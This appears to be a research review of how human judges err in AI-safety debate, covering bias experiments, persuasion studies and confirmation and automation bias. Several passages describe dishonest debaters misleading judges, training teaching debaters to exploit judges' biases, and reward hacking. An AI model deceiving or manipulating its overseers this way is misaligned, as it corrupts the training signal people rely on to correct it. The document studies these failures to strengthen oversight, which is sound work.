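# Systematic errors of human judges in AI debate, and whether they average out in training

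## How debate training uses a human judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a method for training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check. Two AI systems, the debaters, argue for opposing answers. A judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, and the verdict serves as the reward for training both debaters. Debate is one approach to scalable oversight, the search for methods that let people give correct training signals to AI systems whose work they cannot fully check.

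The judge's verdict is the only signal that tells a debater whether it argued well. Nobody supplies the correct answer during training, because anyone who had it could train a model on it directly. The judge's mistakes therefore become errors in the reward, and the value of the method depends on what kind of mistakes judges make. Random mistakes may average out over thousands of verdicts, but debaters can learn to exploit systematic ones.

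### Grading work beyond one's competence

People can teach a machine some tasks by demonstrating them, and others by recognising success even when they couldn't perform the task themselves, such as a robot doing a backflip, an example from Irving and colleagues. For harder tasks, they can do neither. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) listed four reasons why human judgments may be wrong. People have cognitive and ethical biases. They lack knowledge, as when a question about medical malpractice requires both medicine and law. The problem may need more computation than a person can do in the time available. And some right answers depend on a community's customs, which its members may not report correctly if asked in the wrong way.

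Rewarding answers for how good they look makes matters worse. In *Writeup*, an account of debates between people that they ran at OpenAI in late 2019, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues compare this to hiring a physicist and paying them by how good their answers look to a layperson, which results in lazy and incorrect physics.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training AI systems on human preferences, has the same payment structure. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, built an early version for video games and simulated robots. Contractors watched two clips of the system's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one, usually within five seconds. A neural network called a reward predictor then learned to assign rewards that would explain those choices. If R(A) is the total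 reward it assigns to clip A, the predicted chance that a person prefers A to B is

P(A over B) = exp R(A) / (exp R(A) + exp R(B)).

If two clips have equal predicted rewards, a person is predicted to be equally likely to prefer either one, and as the gap between the rewards widens, the predicted probability that the person prefers the clip with the higher reward approaches 1. Meanwhile, the system trained to maximise the predicted reward, and the contractors judged new clips of its behaviour. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what it did. Language models are trained in much the same way, except that people judge written responses instead of clips.

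The training loop optimises for the human evaluator's approval. Barnes and colleagues cite a system that learned the wrong behaviour in a three-dimensional simulator because it looked right in the two-dimensional clip the evaluator saw. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) notes that preferences between written answers can track length, persuasiveness or agreement with the reader's own views. Debate is meant to help the evaluator judge.

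### One debate, step by step

Both debaters receive a question. Irving and colleagues used "Where should I go on vacation?"

Each debater then defends an answer, Alaska for Alice and Bali for Bob. In the 2018 proposal, the debaters choose their own answers and may even choose the same one, so the rules don't force either of them to lie. Experimenters more often assign one correct and one incorrect answer so that they can score the judge. The *honest debater* is the one arguing for the correct answer and the *dishonest debater* is the one arguing for an incorrect answer, regardless of what either believes.

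Next they take turns making short statements, up to a limit. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice replies that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, which makes Alaska look better. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes two weeks. If Alice has no reply, Bob wins. The judge's opinion has flipped twice, and a judge who stopped after Alice's objection would have chosen wrongly. The debaters have also skipped nearly everything one could say about Alaska and Bali. Irving and colleagues propose that strong debaters pick the line of argument that matters most, so the judge can follow one short path instead of a tree of arguments too large for anyone to read.

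The judge then gives a verdict, and the payoff is zero-sum, so one debater gains what the other loses. Reinforcement learning adjusts the debaters' parameters to make the kind of statement that won more likely, and the process repeats with another question. One model can play both debaters (self-play), which keeps the two sides matched in strength. After training, no debate is needed, and a user who asks a question gets the answer the model would have opened with.

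### The learned judge

Debate training needs far more verdicts than people can give. Irving and colleagues proposed solving this as RLHF does, by training a model to predict the human verdict and having it judge most debates. They expected this learned judge to need less training data than the debaters, because they assumed that judging a debate is easier than taking part in one. Showing the same debates to the model and to people would reveal how well the model imitates them, but not which errors it has copied from them.

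Recent work drops human verdicts entirely. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model at Google DeepMind on mathematics problems. The model wrote a solution as the author and attacked it as the critic. A smaller model with fixed parameters, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read both and voted eight times on whether the solution was correct. If six of the eight votes favoured the solution, the author received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The weak judge stands in for a future supervisor who knows less than the system being trained.

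*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) compares ways of producing such reward labels. It argues that endorsing a wrong answer is worse than rejecting a right one, because the first teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while the second only withholds a reward. But the critics in that study were free to agree with the answer. In a zero-sum debate, rejecting a right answer does more harm than that, because it also rewards the critic for a bad objection.

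### Consultancy as the comparison

To find out what the opponent contributes, researchers compare debate with *consultancy*, in which a single AI, or a person in its role, argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge decides whether to believe it. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) tested both protocols with human judges, who answered questions about science-fiction stories they could not read. The debaters, many of them from New York University's debate team, had the full text and could quote short passages from it. Each consultant was randomly assigned the correct or incorrect answer with equal probability, and had twice as much space per turn as a debater so that judges in both protocols received equal amounts of argument.

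Judges picked the correct answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. Dishonest consultants fooled them 40% of the time. When GPT-4 argued in place of humans, judges were about as accurate in debate (78%) as in consultancy (80%), apparently because GPT-4 was poor at both lying and rebuttal.

Michael and colleagues described consultancy as a worst-case variant of RLHF, in which the judge hears one speaker whom they have no reason to trust and who lies outright half the time. This is a harsh baseline because a model trained by RLHF may well be right in more than half its answers, and forcing it to defend answers it would reject can make debate look better by comparison. Elasky and colleagues therefore used *open consultancy*, in which the AI argues for its own answer.

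### A premise about debaters and judges

Irving and colleagues' proposal rests entirely on the claim that in the debate game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this is true, a debater who lies will tend to lose to one who exposes the lie, and they hoped that training would lead both debaters to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. They did not say they had proved the claim, and they considered whether it holds in any particular setting an empirical question.

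This assumption depends on the judge as well as the debaters. Inventing a falsehood that withstands attack must take more skill than finding the flaw in it, but a refutation wins only if the judge accepts it. Once the honest debater has found the flaw, the judge has to see that it is a flaw and give it more weight than whatever else made the false answer attractive. Irving and colleagues include this condition later in the same paper, where they say the assumption holds "given a human judge".

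They also saw how the condition might fail. People show belief bias, a tendency to assess an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge already believes, Bob's rebuttal may depend on premises that both debaters accept and the judge does not. Or the dispute may narrow to a single step in a long proof, and the judge must check that step without knowing what most of the words mean.

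Problems with human judging appeared in early trials of debate. Irving and Askell describe an informal debate about theoretical computer science in which a layperson misunderstood the question and sided with the liar. The honest debater didn't notice the misunderstanding, so it went uncorrected. Barnes and colleagues found that their free-form debates on physics puzzles were unreliable even with very smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. Dishonest debaters dodged questions and steered attention away from the weak part of their case.

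Michael and colleagues, whose judges did much better, reviewed the roughly two dozen debates that ended in a wrong verdict and labeled the causes, often several per debate. In 46% the honest debater left important evidence unused. In 38% the judge missed a clear argument from the honest debater, and in 29% the dishonest debater appealed to a false intuition the judge held. The sample is small, but better debaters alone would not have prevented all of these errors.

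### What nobody knew about the judges

In a 2019 article about the human judge, Irving and Askell suggested that debate amplifies a judge's strengths or weaknesses. A judge who gives up biases when someone points them out could reach better verdicts than any unaided person would. One who welcomes arguments that flatter a prejudice could become more prejudiced, and the best strategy against such a judge might be "quite malicious". In this view, debate works above some threshold of judging ability and fails below it. They offered the threshold as an intuition, warned that it might differ widely from question to question, and said they did not know whether people are above or below it.

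They put the unknowns as seven questions for social scientists:

1. How well does a person judge by default, chosen at random and given no training?
2. Can anyone tell good judges from bad ones, preferably without already having the right answers?
3. Does skill at judging in one field carry over to others?
4. Can practice, feedback or formal training in argument make people better at it?
5. Which kinds of question do people answer well, and does rephrasing a question help?
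6. Would limits on the debaters' style help, for instance by allowing only calm statements of fact? (They thought the opposite might turn out to be true.)
7. Do several judges do better than one, by voting or by talking the case through?

Language models of the time could not sustain such a debate, so they proposed that people play the debaters. A good score would still be weak evidence unless those people were skilled at deceiving, because a judge who sees through a clumsy liar may be fooled by a practised one. AISI's *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, uses these questions as the starting point for its own list, which includes weighting verdicts by the judge's confidence, pooling several people's ratings and giving raters more time.

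### Random and systematic error

AISI's agenda focuses mainly on systematic error and lists idiosyncratic priors, limited attention and moral blind spots among its causes. The rest of this report distinguishes systematic error from random error.

*Random error* varies unpredictably from verdict to verdict, and pooling independent verdicts reduces it. For example, a hurried judge might mix up the debaters' names and vote for the wrong one. This mistake has nothing to do with what either debater said, and another judge would probably not make it on the same debate. If three judges each independently make such mistakes in 10% of their verdicts, their majority verdict is wrong about 3% of the time.

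*Systematic error* recurs in the same direction on the same kind of question or argument, so pooling judgments does not remove it. Suppose three judges all take technical vocabulary as a sign of expertise. They will all slightly favour a debater who adds jargon, whether the debater's answer is right or wrong. Liu and colleagues tested four kinds of rhetorical manipulation on human debate judges and found an average shift of 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them. Kenton and colleagues stress that training can teach debaters to exploit this kind of bias.

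Early RLHF accounted only for random errors by human judges. Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a contractor answered at random, so they adjusted the predicted probability P of a given answer to 0.9P + 0.05, which never exceeds 95%. This formula does not correct for systematic errors. If contractors had consistently favored some irrelevant feature, the reward model would have learned to reward it as something people want. Irving and colleagues made the related point that a model trained to reproduce human answers can go beyond its data only by removing "unsystematic errors".

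There are three ways in which a judge's errors might nevertheless average out in debate training.

One way to average across judges is to have several people judge the same debate and let the majority decide. Irving and colleagues suggested this as one remedy for belief bias. It works to the extent that the judges err on different cases, and Irving and Askell cautioned that a majority vote makes weakly good judgment stronger and weakly bad judgment worse.

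**Across many debates.** Even with one judge per debate, no single verdict decides what the debaters learn. A lie that wins once because of a judge's random mistake will lose most of the next fifty times, so the mistake has little effect on training. But errors cancel out only if they are unrelated to anything the debaters can control. A judge's preference for jargon doesn't cancel out, because it biases verdicts in the same direction whenever jargon appears. Similarly, averaging the eight votes in Kenton and colleagues' set-up reduces random variation in the model's judgments but keeps any preference that all eight votes share.

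Debate differs from other training methods in that a judge's errors may cancel between the two debaters. If both sides can use the same trick, its effects may cancel within a single exchange and leave the merits to decide. Self-play helps by giving both sides the same skills, but the trick must also help the honest debater as much as the dishonest one. Jargon might help both equally, whereas a false belief that the judge already holds helps only the debater whose answer agrees with it. Liu and colleagues' 8.6-point result doesn't show how much cancels, because they applied each manipulation to only one side's speeches.

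## How wording, order and emotion move human judges

The 8.6-point shift comes from an experiment in which Liu and colleagues tried to separate the effect of rhetoric from the effect of being right. In debates about detective stories, they gave the same rhetorical devices sometimes to the debater accusing the real culprit and sometimes to the debater accusing an innocent person. A device that wins votes for whichever side uses it is a source of systematic error.

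### Four mysteries and 68 debates

The stories are short mysteries with published solutions, about a missing star quarterback, a missing diamond necklace, a missing briefcase and a stolen school trophy. Language models played both debaters. One accused the culprit, and the other accused the innocent suspect whom readers on a mystery website had found most suspicious overall.

Each debate had six turns. The debaters described the case, then argued, then rebutted. They could interpret the facts of the story but not invent new ones. The judges never saw the story, so everything they knew about the crime came from two debaters with opposite aims.

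For each story, the researchers first produced a plain debate. A model then rewrote one debater's argument and rebuttal around a device and left the rest unchanged. With four stories, four devices, two sides and two versions of each, this produced 64 altered debates, or 68 debates including the four plain ones.

To anchor the judge, a debater chose one fact from the opening and measured all the later evidence against it. A debater using fallacies chose from seven, including the false dilemma (treating two explanations as the only possible ones) and the straw man (attacking an exaggerated version of the opponent's claim). A debater using jargon might call a witness's mistake about the time a "localized temporal inconsistency". To make an argument longer, a debater added a second supporting reason and facts to back it up. Liu and colleagues left out confirmation bias, the pull of prior beliefs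 (covered in the next section), because it is hard to manipulate through text alone.

The researchers recruited 400 people through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies, and kept 369 after removing those who read implausibly fast or could not say what the story was about. Each person judged one debate; 72 read a plain debate and 297 read one with a device in it. Participants earned $4.50 for about 15 minutes, plus $0.50 if they accused the real culprit.

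### The size of the shift

Call the first speaker side A and the second speaker side B, and let P be the probability that a judge picks side A. Let X be +1 if side A uses a device, −1 if side B does, and 0 in a plain debate. Liu and colleagues fitted a logistic regression:

log(P / (1 − P)) = α + βX.

Here α measures how far judges lean towards side A when nobody uses a device, and β measures how far a device pulls them towards whoever uses it. X is positive when side A uses the device and negative when side B does, so both kinds of debate contribute to one estimate of β, and a general preference for side A is not mistaken for an effect of the device. The fit gave α = 0.448 and β = 0.366, which means a judge has a 69.3% chance of choosing side A when A uses a device and a 52.0% chance when B does. The shift is half that gap, 8.6 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 2.9 to 14.2.

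A simple count gives the same result. The two sides used devices equally often, so judges who ignored the devices would have chosen the side that used one about half the time. The actual judges chose that side in 174 of 297 debates (58.6%).

The plain debates fit this picture less well. In those, 70.8% of judges chose side A, slightly more than the 66.9% who chose A when A had a device. When B had the device, A's share fell to 49.7%. Taken alone, these figures suggest that the devices helped the second speaker considerably and the first speaker not at all. But with only 72 judges, the plain-debate figure could easily be ten points off. The regression, which assumes that a device has the same effect on either side, estimates it at 61.0%. The pooled shift is fairly secure, but little data supports the assumption that it is symmetrical.

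The estimates for the separate devices are much less certain:

| Device | Judges | Shift towards the user (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | 74 | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Fallacies | 76 | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 |
| Jargon | 75 | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Length | 72 | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 |

The estimated effects of all four devices are in the same direction, but every interval includes zero, so none is statistically significant alone. A test also did not find any difference between them. The experiment therefore supports a claim about the four devices as a group but doesn't show which of them matters.

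The longer speech also contained more evidence, and a judge who prefers a case with two reasons to a case with one is not obviously making a mistake.

### How far the result carries over to training

Six language models judged each altered debate before any person saw it. The researchers kept the debate only if at least one model switched to the side with the device and none switched away from it. Otherwise, they generated a new version. The 8.6 points therefore measure the effect of wording that had already swayed a model, and jargon picked at random might have a smaller effect. Training would also favour wording that wins, but it would test far more versions against the judge's own verdicts, so a trained debater might sway judges more than these debates did. Liu and colleagues trained no debaters and told the models which devices to use, so they did not test whether debaters would come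 to use them unprompted.

The design also kept the opponent's text the same, so its rebuttal addressed the substance of the accusation but never how the accuser presented it. In a real debate, the honest debater could point out that the "localized temporal inconsistency" is a witness getting the time slightly wrong. Irving and colleagues' case for debate depends on such replies, but the experiment did not test how well they work. Only one debater used a device at a time, and the section on training covers what happens when both do.

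The study had no comparison group that heard a single speaker, as judges do in consultancy, so the data can't show whether the same devices would have moved people more or less without an opponent. The paper's title calls debate "compromised" by cognitive biases, which is fair if it means that an opponent's presence does not make judges immune to them.

### Speaking first

Judges were right 63% of the time when the honest debater spoke first and 41% when the honest debater spoke second. The gap was wider in the plain debates, at 75% against 32%. Judges also sided with the debater who used a device more often when that debater spoke first (67%) than second (50%).

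Across both orders, Liu and colleagues' judges were right about 52% of the time, barely better than chance. Michael and colleagues' judges, who could see short verified quotations and question the debaters, reached 84%. Liu and colleagues' judges may have relied on style and order partly because they had little other information from the six short speeches. If so, style and order would matter less in debates that give judges more information, but the experiment did not vary how much information judges received.

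The order effect that Liu and colleagues report may be confounded with the difficulty of the stories. They regard it as free of confounding because the honest debater spoke first in half of the stories. But each story had one fixed order, so the comparison is between the quarterback and necklace stories and the briefcase and trophy stories, and the second pair might have been harder to judge. Among the judges who explained their verdicts, accuracy was 72% on the quarterback, 66% on the necklace, 51% on the trophy and 29% on the briefcase.

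Readers of the original stories found the quarterback and the trophy easy, with far more of them voting for the culprit than for the rival suspect, and were more divided over the necklace and the briefcase. Each order therefore had one easy story and one hard one, a rough sign that difficulty is less likely to explain the whole gap. But the debate judges worked from six speeches instead of the story, and a case that is easy to solve from the story may not be easy to judge from a debate. Running every story in both orders would settle the question, and swapping the speakers can also cancel an order effect when pooling verdicts.

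A real order effect is plausible in this format because the judge knew nothing about the crime until the first speaker described it, using facts selected to favour one side. The opponent then had to change an impression the judge had already formed. A judge who had read the story might be harder to influence this way.

### Judges who noticed and judges who didn't

After the verdict, the researchers asked the judges whether either side had argued in a biased way. Of the 297 judges who had read a debate with a device, 55% said yes, compared with 49% of those who had read a plain debate. The small gap suggests that most of those who reported bias were guessing. Only 88 of the 297 (30%) named the side that had used the device, and 33 (11%) also identified the device.

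The 88 judges who correctly identified the side using the trick had voted for that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Spotting the trick may have protected them, but the question came after the verdict, and people who had just rejected a side may have been more willing to call it biased. The 88 were about as accurate as the rest, with 52% choosing the culprit compared with 51%. A judge who marks down a debater for using jargon is right to do so only if that debater is also wrong, and in this experiment half the debaters who used jargon were right.

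Irving and Askell asked whether anyone could identify good judges without already knowing the answers. Confidence and self-reported familiarity did not identify them here. Judges who reported the highest confidence were right less than half the time, and each extra point on the seven-point confidence scale raised the odds of siding with the debater who used a device by about 19%, though that estimate only just reached significance. People who said they knew detective stories well were correct 42% of the time, compared with 58% for people who didn't. Familiarity with the device used made no difference to whether judges followed it.

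Two researchers coded 242 written explanations by the main reason each judge gave. Judges whose main reason was physical evidence were right 77% of the time (43 of 56), compared with 46% for those who gave other reasons.

However, almost all of the 56 came from two stories, and the pattern holds in only one of them. In the necklace case, the culprit's pointed heels had left marks in the bedroom carpet. Judges who relied on physical evidence were right in 29 of 34 cases, while the others were right in 4 of 16. Many of the others had focused on the innocent colonel's opportunity to take the necklace. One explained that the winning side "highlights the colonel's baggy suit with large pockets". But in the quarterback case, judges who cited physical evidence were right 63% of the time, compared with 76% for the rest. Attending to physical evidence helps when it identifies the culprit. It didn't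 protect judges from the devices, since those who cited physical evidence still sided with the debater using them 69% of the time.

### Checklists and scoring criteria

Liu and colleagues suggest that before judges decide, they should rate the support for each claim, the logic that connects it to the conclusion, and the replies to counterarguments. Competitive debating already uses score sheets with explicit criteria like these.

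According to Liu and colleagues, Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich showed in 2007 that professional court judges are prone to quick, intuitive thinking, and proposed checklists and structured lists of factors to make them deliberate. Liu and colleagues add that such measures have reduced the variation between judges' decisions.

That is encouraging, but less variation does not mean fewer wrong verdicts. If all judges fill in the same form, their individual lapses should shrink and they should agree more often. They might also agree on the wrong side if jargon leads them all to give a speech high marks for evidence. The court result concerns random error, which pooling can reduce anyway, and does not show whether a checklist reduces systematic error.

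The experiment offers weak evidence that a debate can score well on general criteria and still contain faults those criteria should catch. Every debate had to pass a rubric adapted from competitive debating, in which a language model marked each side on six qualities, including evidence and argumentation. Each side needed at least 27 points out of 30, and the debates with planted fallacies met that standard too. The evidence is weak because a side with full marks elsewhere could lose three points on argumentation and still pass, and a person might have marked more strictly.

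More specific criteria might work better. To guard against jargon, a judge could ask whether the conclusion still follows when ordinary words replace the technical terms. The judge could answer that without knowing who is right. Looking for physical evidence would have helped with the necklace but perhaps not with the quarterback. Liu and colleagues didn't test any checklist, so we can only guess how much these criteria would help a debate judge.

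### Emotional appeals

A debater can also try to make the judge pity one suspect or resent another. In *A Data Blueprint for Adjudicating AI Debate*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues say that emotional framing, verbosity and confidence can affect verdicts, but the experiment with the detective stories did not include emotional framing. No debate experiment appears to have isolated the effect of emotion. The closest evidence comes from people comparing single arguments, and from conversations in which an AI tries to persuade someone without an opponent.

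Chen and Eger (2025), in *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?*, came closest to separating emotion from content. They collected 250 pairs of arguments in English and German, many from parliamentary debates. Each pair contained one emotional and one calm argument for the same position. GPT-4o then rewrote the emotional argument to be calmer and the calm one to be more emotional, keeping the claims the same. Raters compared a sample of the rewrites with the originals and scored their similarity in content at 4.5 out of 5.

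Other people then chose the more convincing argument in each pair, and the researchers checked whether changing the emotion changed the ranking. They did not ask anyone to compare an argument with its own rewrite, because people might then have answered based on whether they think emotion ought to count. The ranking stayed the same in more than half of the comparisons. When it changed, more emotional wording helped an argument more often than it hurt it, especially in arguments from political debates.

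This suggests a modest average effect, but individual emotions may have larger ones. Chen and Eger measured only how strong the emotion was, and cite earlier work by Greschner and Klinger in which joy and pride made arguments more convincing and anger made them less so. Opposite effects like these would partly cancel out in a measure that combines all emotions. A debater trained on judges' verdicts would have no reason to use emotions that make its arguments less convincing.

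*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) compared eight strategies, including emotional appeals, that an AI used in conversations about real petitions. On average, talking to the AI raised the share of people who signed by 19.7 percentage points compared with a neutral chat. Every strategy worked, and the differences between them were small. Combining all the strategies had the largest effect, at 23.7 points, followed by helping people plan how they would act (21.2) and building up from small commitments (20.6). Supplying information about the issue had the smallest, at 16.2, so the effect of emotional appeals was between 16.2 and 20.6 points.

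Information about the issue was the weakest strategy for getting people to sign the petition but among the strongest for changing their attitudes to it, and some of the other strategies hardly changed attitudes at all. Across the eight strategies, the effect on attitudes did not correlate significantly with the effect on signing. A debate verdict seems closer to the attitude measure, because a judge reports a belief and need not act on it. If that is right, a debater would gain more from making many claims than from appealing to emotion. But the petition study asked for opinions on causes, and a judge deciding which of two suspects is guilty may respond differently.

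### Persuasion by volume

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides more evidence on the effect of supplying information. In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The researchers instructed the AI to persuade by providing information. The human persuaders included 56 elite competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics and prepared in advance. They moved people 8.3 points further than a neutral conversation did, and the AI moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did.

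Most of the AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. In a second experiment, the researchers limited the AI's replies to roughly the length and speed of the debaters'. The number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to about 12, and its advantage disappeared, leaving it level with debaters who had by then practised against it for several hours.

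Across the human and AI groups, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far people's views shifted. The number of accurate claims accounted for 75%, and the number of words also predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether people felt that their partner had lied or made things up. These are correlations, and Hackenburg and colleagues can't say whether each claim adds a little, whether more claims raise the odds of including one that suits the listener, or whether people treat a long list as a sign of a strong case.

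This helps to interpret the length device, whose users gave a second reason along with the extra words. It also points to something debate rules can control. Equal word limits stop one side from producing more than the other, although two fluent debaters with generous limits could still give the judge more claims than anyone can check. Neither the human persuaders nor the AI in these experiments faced an opponent who could expose a false claim, so the setting resembles consultancy more than debate.

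This study addresses emotion only indirectly. In 71% of the human conversations, the persuaders said they had relied more on stories, shared values or attentive listening than on facts, and those conversations were no more persuasive than the factual ones. This is evidence against a large advantage for a personal approach, but stories and listening are not the same as emotional appeals, and the persuaders were describing their own methods.

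In a fourth experiment, an AI competed with professional fundraisers for donations to Save the Children. Each person could donate any part of a £1 bonus, and the AI raised 14.7 pence more per person than the fundraisers. The researchers told it to offer concrete facts about what a donation achieves. Yet people also rated it higher than the fundraisers for arousing emotion, and for the six other influences the researchers asked about. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that such ratings may partly reflect a general feeling of having been convinced. The ratings also can't be used to separate an emotional appeal from an informative one, since facts about children in need may well be moving.

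*Mind What You Ask For* (2025) reports that asking language models for emotional rather than rational persuasion can also make their text more cognitively complex, so these prompts don't isolate the effect of emotion. Testing that effect in debate would require keeping the claims fixed, as Chen and Eger did, and including an opponent. A study could use the same detective stories, rewrite one debater's speeches to arouse more feeling about the same facts, and let the other debater respond.

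## How prior beliefs shape verdicts, and how far debate corrects them

A judge's prior belief favours the same answer whoever argues for it, unlike a preference for jargon or length, so self-play can't cancel out its effect. If most judges think nobody has ever built a supersonic airliner, a debater who says otherwise starts at a disadvantage in every debate on the subject.

A judge can hold a prior belief and still weigh evidence correctly, by multiplying the prior odds by the strength of the new evidence. Suppose a judge is 80% sure of the wrong answer, which is odds of 4 to 1. If the honest debater's case is worth 6 to 1 in the other direction, the honest debater wins. *Confirmation bias* is the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes and to undervalue the rest. A judge who, because of this bias, counts the same case as worth only 3 to 1 will choose the wrong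 answer. Judges with a false belief can therefore go wrong either because the arguments were too weak to outweigh it or because they discounted good arguments. Three recent studies measured how often people with such beliefs end up wrong, but none separates the two causes.

The belief can also come from the AI. *Automation bias* is the tendency to assume that a machine's answer is correct and to pay too little attention to evidence against it. If the machine gives every judge the same wrong answer, this bias pushes them all towards that answer.

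### When the judge has seen the AI's answer

In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied people who knew that an AI was usually but not always right. They first re-examined a result from *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), in which Bowman, Hyun and colleagues found that people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone. Bowman and colleagues suggested that cross-examining the model had helped.

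On factual exam questions, Recchia and colleagues found that participants took an average of 4.5 turns before giving a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one. In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. This pattern would appear if participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. A person and a model using this strategy can do better together than either would alone because each knows things the other doesn't, even if the person never detects an error. This advantage shrinks as models learn more of what their judges know.

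The reanalysis doesn't prove that people used this strategy, because they may have talked longer about harder questions, which they were more likely to get wrong anyway. On reading-comprehension questions, conversation length was unrelated to accuracy.

The researchers then tested people on questions where few would know more than the model. Each of the 192 participants answered four two-option questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. When asked directly, the model was right on exactly three of each person's four questions. Participants made a first guess, talked to the model and answered again. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by accepting the model's direct answer every time.

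On the 192 questions where that answer was wrong, participants ended up right only 72 times (38%). In 20 of those cases, the model switched to the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, participants caught it contradicting itself or worked out the answer from what it told them. A model that makes consistent mistakes would give them fewer such clues.

Half the participants first read two arguments written by the model, one for each answer, much like a one-round debate without rebuttals. These participants moved less towards the model's answer than the others did. They were also more accurate on questions the model had got wrong, though this result comes from an unplanned analysis. Overall accuracy was 73% with the arguments and 69% without them, and the planned tests found no significant benefit.

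A second experiment gave people more time and access to the internet. Over several weeks, 106 freelancers each worked through 48 questions. They estimated the probability of each option, read GPT-4's reasoned answer (again right 75% of the time), and gave a new estimate. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes and gave a final estimate. Half the freelancers also received a list of questions, written by the model, to help them check its answer. The list did not improve accuracy, which was 73% with it and 74% without it.

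After their research, participants became more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. This was also true of a later group who earned $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people grew more confident in the AI's conclusion whenever they found support for any of its claims. But on some questions, the available evidence may have been misleading whatever the person believed beforehand. Ten other people who researched the questions without seeing the AI's answer also scored 73%. That group is too small to be conclusive, and the equal averages could hide that seeing the AI's answer helped people when it was right and hurt them when it was wrong.

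In an ordinary debate, the same model can argue both sides, and the judge need not know which answer it prefers, though the judge can sometimes guess. Recchia and colleagues give the example of evaluators deciding whether a powerful system is aligned, meaning that it pursues the goals people intended. The evaluators know the system will claim to be aligned, and its competence at other tasks may incline them to believe it before the debate begins.

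### Beliefs that judges bring with them

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on people with opposed views of COVID-19. The judges were 34 people with mainstream scientific views and 34 sceptics, selected from 650 candidates. They assessed factual claims from a set of 121 that experts had checked against journal articles. They gave a first answer and a confidence rating, went through a debate or a consultancy with GPT-4o, and answered again. In both protocols the AI could cite sources and the judges could ask questions. The judges completed 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

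Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while in consultancy it fell from 61.4% to 60.0%. Mainstream judges gained 6.9 points from debate compared with their own first answers, and sceptics gained 7.0. The improvements in the paper's abstract, 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics, compare accuracy after debate with accuracy after consultancy, though the sceptics' difference is not statistically significant. The difference is larger for mainstream judges because consultancy lowered their accuracy by 7.5 points and raised the sceptics' by 5.0.

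Before debate, mainstream judges judged 64.2% of the claims correctly and sceptics 62.0%, so their opposed views of the pandemic evidently made little difference to their accuracy. The study supports the view that debate helps people on both sides of a controversy about equally, but it can't show that debate corrects errors caused by the controversial belief, because that belief caused few errors.

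Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used beliefs that did produce errors. They wrote pairs of true and false statements about 10 developments in science and technology that many people know little about, including quantum computers, images of black holes and supersonic aircraft. Participants first chose between two general statements, such as whether or not people have built reliable supersonic aircraft. This choice sorted them into judges with correct beliefs and judges with erroneous ones.

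They then chose between two specific statements. For supersonic aircraft, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which constrained an existing market. The false one was that the government funded research into such flights and later decided they were not viable. Someone who thinks supersonic aircraft never worked will tend to choose the false statement. Across the experiments with people, participants' specific answers matched their general beliefs about two-thirds of the time.

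Participants next read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three turns each of at most 100 words, and chose again. Each person judged only one debate. The whole study kept responses from 507 people, of whom 92 judged a debate alone and answered the question it had addressed, and 80 took part in a consultancy. (Some of the others judged in panels, which the next section covers.)

Accuracy in debate rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = .028 after correction for multiple tests). In consultancy it went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

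The debate group happened to start ten points lower, which complicates the comparison. A group that starts below 50% will drift towards it if some judges are guessing and guess again. But this can explain only a small part of the gain, because random switching would have turned about seven right answers wrong for every ten it corrected, whereas debate turned four wrong and corrected 19. The evidence that debate works better than consultancy is weaker. The researchers tested each protocol against its own starting point, and the two final accuracies are so close that chance could easily explain the difference in groups of this size.

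### How much of the error remains

In Carro and colleagues' study, judges with a correct general belief were right 61.7% of the time before the debate and 70.2% after it. Judges with a mistaken belief went from 20.0% to 44.4%. The gap between the groups shrank from 42 points to 26, so debate reduced the error associated with the false belief but did not remove it.

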